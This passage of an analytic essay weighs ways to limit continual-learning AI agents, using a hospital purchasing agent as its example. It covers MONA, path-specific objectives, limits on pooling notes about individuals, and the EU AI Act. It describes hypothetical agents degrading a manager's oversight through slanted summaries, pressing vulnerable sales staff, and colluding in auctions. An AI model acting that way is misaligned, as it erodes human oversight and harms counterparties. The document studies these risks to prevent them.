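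MONA also reduces performance, because an overseer can't approve a brilliant move that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems. The loss may be smaller in bargaining than in a game like Go, because an experienced negotiator can usually see why an offer is good. Nobody seems to know whether it is, since the researchers' one test that resembled bargaining was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this at times, even encoding their price limits in their bids, but they settled on honest competition under both ordinary training and MONA.

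### Giving no credit for changing people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more direct approach. It calls a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. The method calculates the agent's reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default behaviour. The agent may still affect people's beliefs, but it gets no reward for doing so.

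They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. Under the new objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

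The researchers also tested the method on a simulated service that recommends articles. Ordinary training rewarded the service for making users' tastes more predictable. Removing that reward slowed the change in tastes with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. Tastes still changed, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations had some effect.

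The hospitals could treat the manager's attention as delicate and give the agent no credit for weakening it. The manager caught 80 per cent of bad proposals in January, so the developer would score the agent on 1 − 0.8b, where b is the share of its proposals that are bad, even if the manager's catch rate later changed. Suppose 20 of every 100 proposals are bad. If the agent's summaries made the manager catch only 50 per cent of them, approvals would rise from 84 to 90 per 100, but the agent's score would stay at 0.84. If the agent cut its bad proposals to 12.5 per 100, its score would rise to 0.90.

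This is probably the best-designed of the limits on reward, but it requires knowing what people would have done otherwise. The developer can estimate b from audits, but it is much harder to estimate what a supplier would have offered if the agent had never made a saleswoman nervous. The researchers acknowledge that experiments alone generally can't identify such effects over more than one step. Someone must also decide what counts as delicate. The developer can't rule out all influence, because a negotiator's job is to change what the other side agrees to. It would have to credit the agent for changing the supplier's offer but not for changing the saleswoman's fear of losing the account, and many tactics change both.

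The method also protects people only from changes the agent has a reason to cause. The manager would still get out of practice at negotiating, just as the simulated users' tastes kept changing.

### Limiting whom the agent deals with

The hospitals can also control whom the agent can learn from. They could let it bargain over prices but not let it propose changes to the approval rules, sit in on committee business or lobby for a candidate. This would prevent most of its practice in politics. The hospitals would lose little, because people can still make such proposals. The limit is less effective if skills carry over from one role to another, since winning four surgeons' support for a glove is also practice in building a coalition.

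Restricting whom an agent deals with would protect some of the people it could most easily exploit. The hospitals might allow it to deal with suppliers' trained sales staff but not with patients, bereaved families or a sole trader who depends on one hospital for most of his income. This works only when the hospitals can recognise vulnerable people in advance. A professional buyer would not know that a salesman was about to lose his house, although the agent might find out in conversation.

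Limits on duration have bigger drawbacks. If the hospitals assigned a fresh copy of the agent to each supplier every six months, no copy could build up a detailed picture of one salesperson. But a copy that expects to be gone in six months has less reason to keep its promises, and the new copy might not know what the old one had promised. A written list of commitments would solve part of this problem.

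Telling people they are dealing with an AI lets them decide how much to trust it and what to reveal. A salesman may be less willing to mention his bonus to a system that could remember it for years. Disclosure may also change the bargaining, since players in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment reasoned differently against language models than against people. Disclosure does not show people what the agent has learned about them.

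A ban on pooling notes about individuals may offer the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. The supplier pattern described earlier took nine years to detect because detection required about 36 contracts and the supplier signed only four a year. The same arithmetic applies to an agent looking for a salesperson's weak points. If 30 hospitals each sign four contracts a year with the same salesperson and their agents share notes, the agents reach 36 contracts in less than four months. Without pooling, each agent would have only the records of its own negotiations. The hospitals would lose some shared information that helps their agents be courteous, such as that a representative dislikes phone calls, but each agent could learn this for itself. Agents could still share general lessons, such as that new sales staff give way more easily near the end of a quarter.

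### What EU law requires

If the hospitals are in the European Union, the AI Act already requires some of these limits. The EU published the Act in July 2024. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes listed in the Act or built into certain regulated products. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. A timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, shows the whole Act in effect in 2028.

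The hospitals' agent would probably not count as high-risk. The Act's list includes systems for hiring and managing workers, deciding who gets essential public benefits, and influencing how people vote in elections or referendums. It doesn't include systems for buying medical supplies or influencing a hospital committee's vote.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it reach the purchasing agent? |
|---|---|---|
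| Article 5, manipulation | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Yes, but few of its likely tactics would do enough harm |
| Article 50, transparency | Systems that deal directly with people must tell them they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | Yes |
| Article 15(4), feedback loops | High-risk systems that keep learning must limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions | Probably not |
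| Article 43(4), changes fixed in advance | High-risk systems that keep learning need no new assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first one | Probably not |
| Article 72, monitoring after sale | Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how they perform in use | Probably not |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Signatories with the most capable models must assess the risk of harmful manipulation | Only through the model it runs on |

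The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. It also covers techniques that distort decisions even if that was not their objective. But the techniques must be subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative", and it is unclear whether that includes a habit nobody planned, such as sending deals for approval late on Fridays. The requirement of significant harm is a bigger obstacle to applying the ban, because a supplier that accepts a slightly worse price, or a hospital that pays 4 per cent too much, would have trouble showing such harm.

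A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It too requires significant harm, and a saleswoman's inexperience would probably not count as such a vulnerability. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, but they don't affect the agent because they concern intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

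The disclosure rule would have the clearest effect. The agent would have to tell suppliers' staff that it is an AI unless that was already obvious. The law firm COBALT notes that the transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, despite the delay for high-risk systems, and that the European Commission has published guidelines on them.

Even if the rules for learning systems applied, they would only partly fit the problem. The rule on feedback loops is meant for systems that reinforce their own errors, like the earlier agent that caused the opposition it had predicted. An agent that gets better at pressing nervous sales staff is learning something accurate, and the rule barely covers that. The rule on changes fixed in advance works well when the provider can say what a system will learn, such as how quickly each supplier answers, but a provider can't describe a tactic the agent hasn't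 discovered yet.

The voluntary code of practice, dated July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It focuses mainly on manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. That fits the routes to catastrophe described earlier much better than it fits an agent working in a purchasing department. But the duty to assess these risks falls on the company that makes the model, which may never see the notes an agent writes at a hospital.

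The hospitals could fill much of this gap themselves when they buy the agent. Their contract could require the agent's notes to be readable, forbid sharing notes about individuals and give the hospitals the right to an audit. It would protect their suppliers less, because the suppliers are not parties to it.

### What the limits cost

Learning in use has benefits. The Oxford Initiative describes a programming assistant that repeats a mistake its user has corrected a hundred times and doesn't know about any tool released since its training. A purchasing agent that could never learn might likewise offer a surgeon the same unsuitable glove every year. Learning could also make agents safer. The LessWrong post suggests that when an agent behaves badly in a new situation, its developer could quickly retrain it to handle such situations properly, and a rule requiring weeks of testing before every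 change would delay that.

Better deals are a more complicated benefit, because some of what the hospitals gain is money a supplier loses. Suppose a buyer and a supplier each have an agent and split the gains from a deal evenly. If only one side's agent learns freely, that side gets 52 per cent and the other gets 48. If both agents learn freely, each side gets 50 again. Each side does better by dropping its limits, whatever the other side does, but if both drop them, neither ends up better off. In this example, a limit that applied to everyone would cost them nothing.

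Other lessons make the whole deal more valuable. If the agent learns that a pump supplier can train nurses cheaply while its factory is half idle, both sides can gain, and a limit that prevented this learning would be a loss. The best limits would block tactics that only move money from one side to the other or get a bad deal past the manager, while leaving the agent free to find better trades. Keeping overseers' reactions out of the reward and refusing to pool notes about individuals come fairly close to this. Wiping the agent's memory every three months falls short because it removes good lessons along with bad ones.

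Competition makes even cheap limits harder to keep. A hospital group that accepts limits may pay slightly more than a rival that doesn't, and a developer that offers only limited agents may lose customers. This pressure grows with the advantage of unrestricted agents. Few customers will pay extra for an agent whose weights keep changing if one that learns through readable notes does nearly as well. But if the gap is large, even companies that would rather sell limited agents may start selling unrestricted ones, according to the LessWrong post.

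Competition also affects some limits more than others. A buyer can easily see that an agent negotiates lower prices, but not that the manager overseeing it still catches four bad proposals out of five. Limits that protect the hospitals' own oversight are in their interest even if no rival adopts them, but the hospitals will be tempted to drop them unless somebody measures how well that oversight works. Limits that protect suppliers' staff are the most likely to need a law or an industry-wide agreement, because the staff who benefit from them don't choose the agent.
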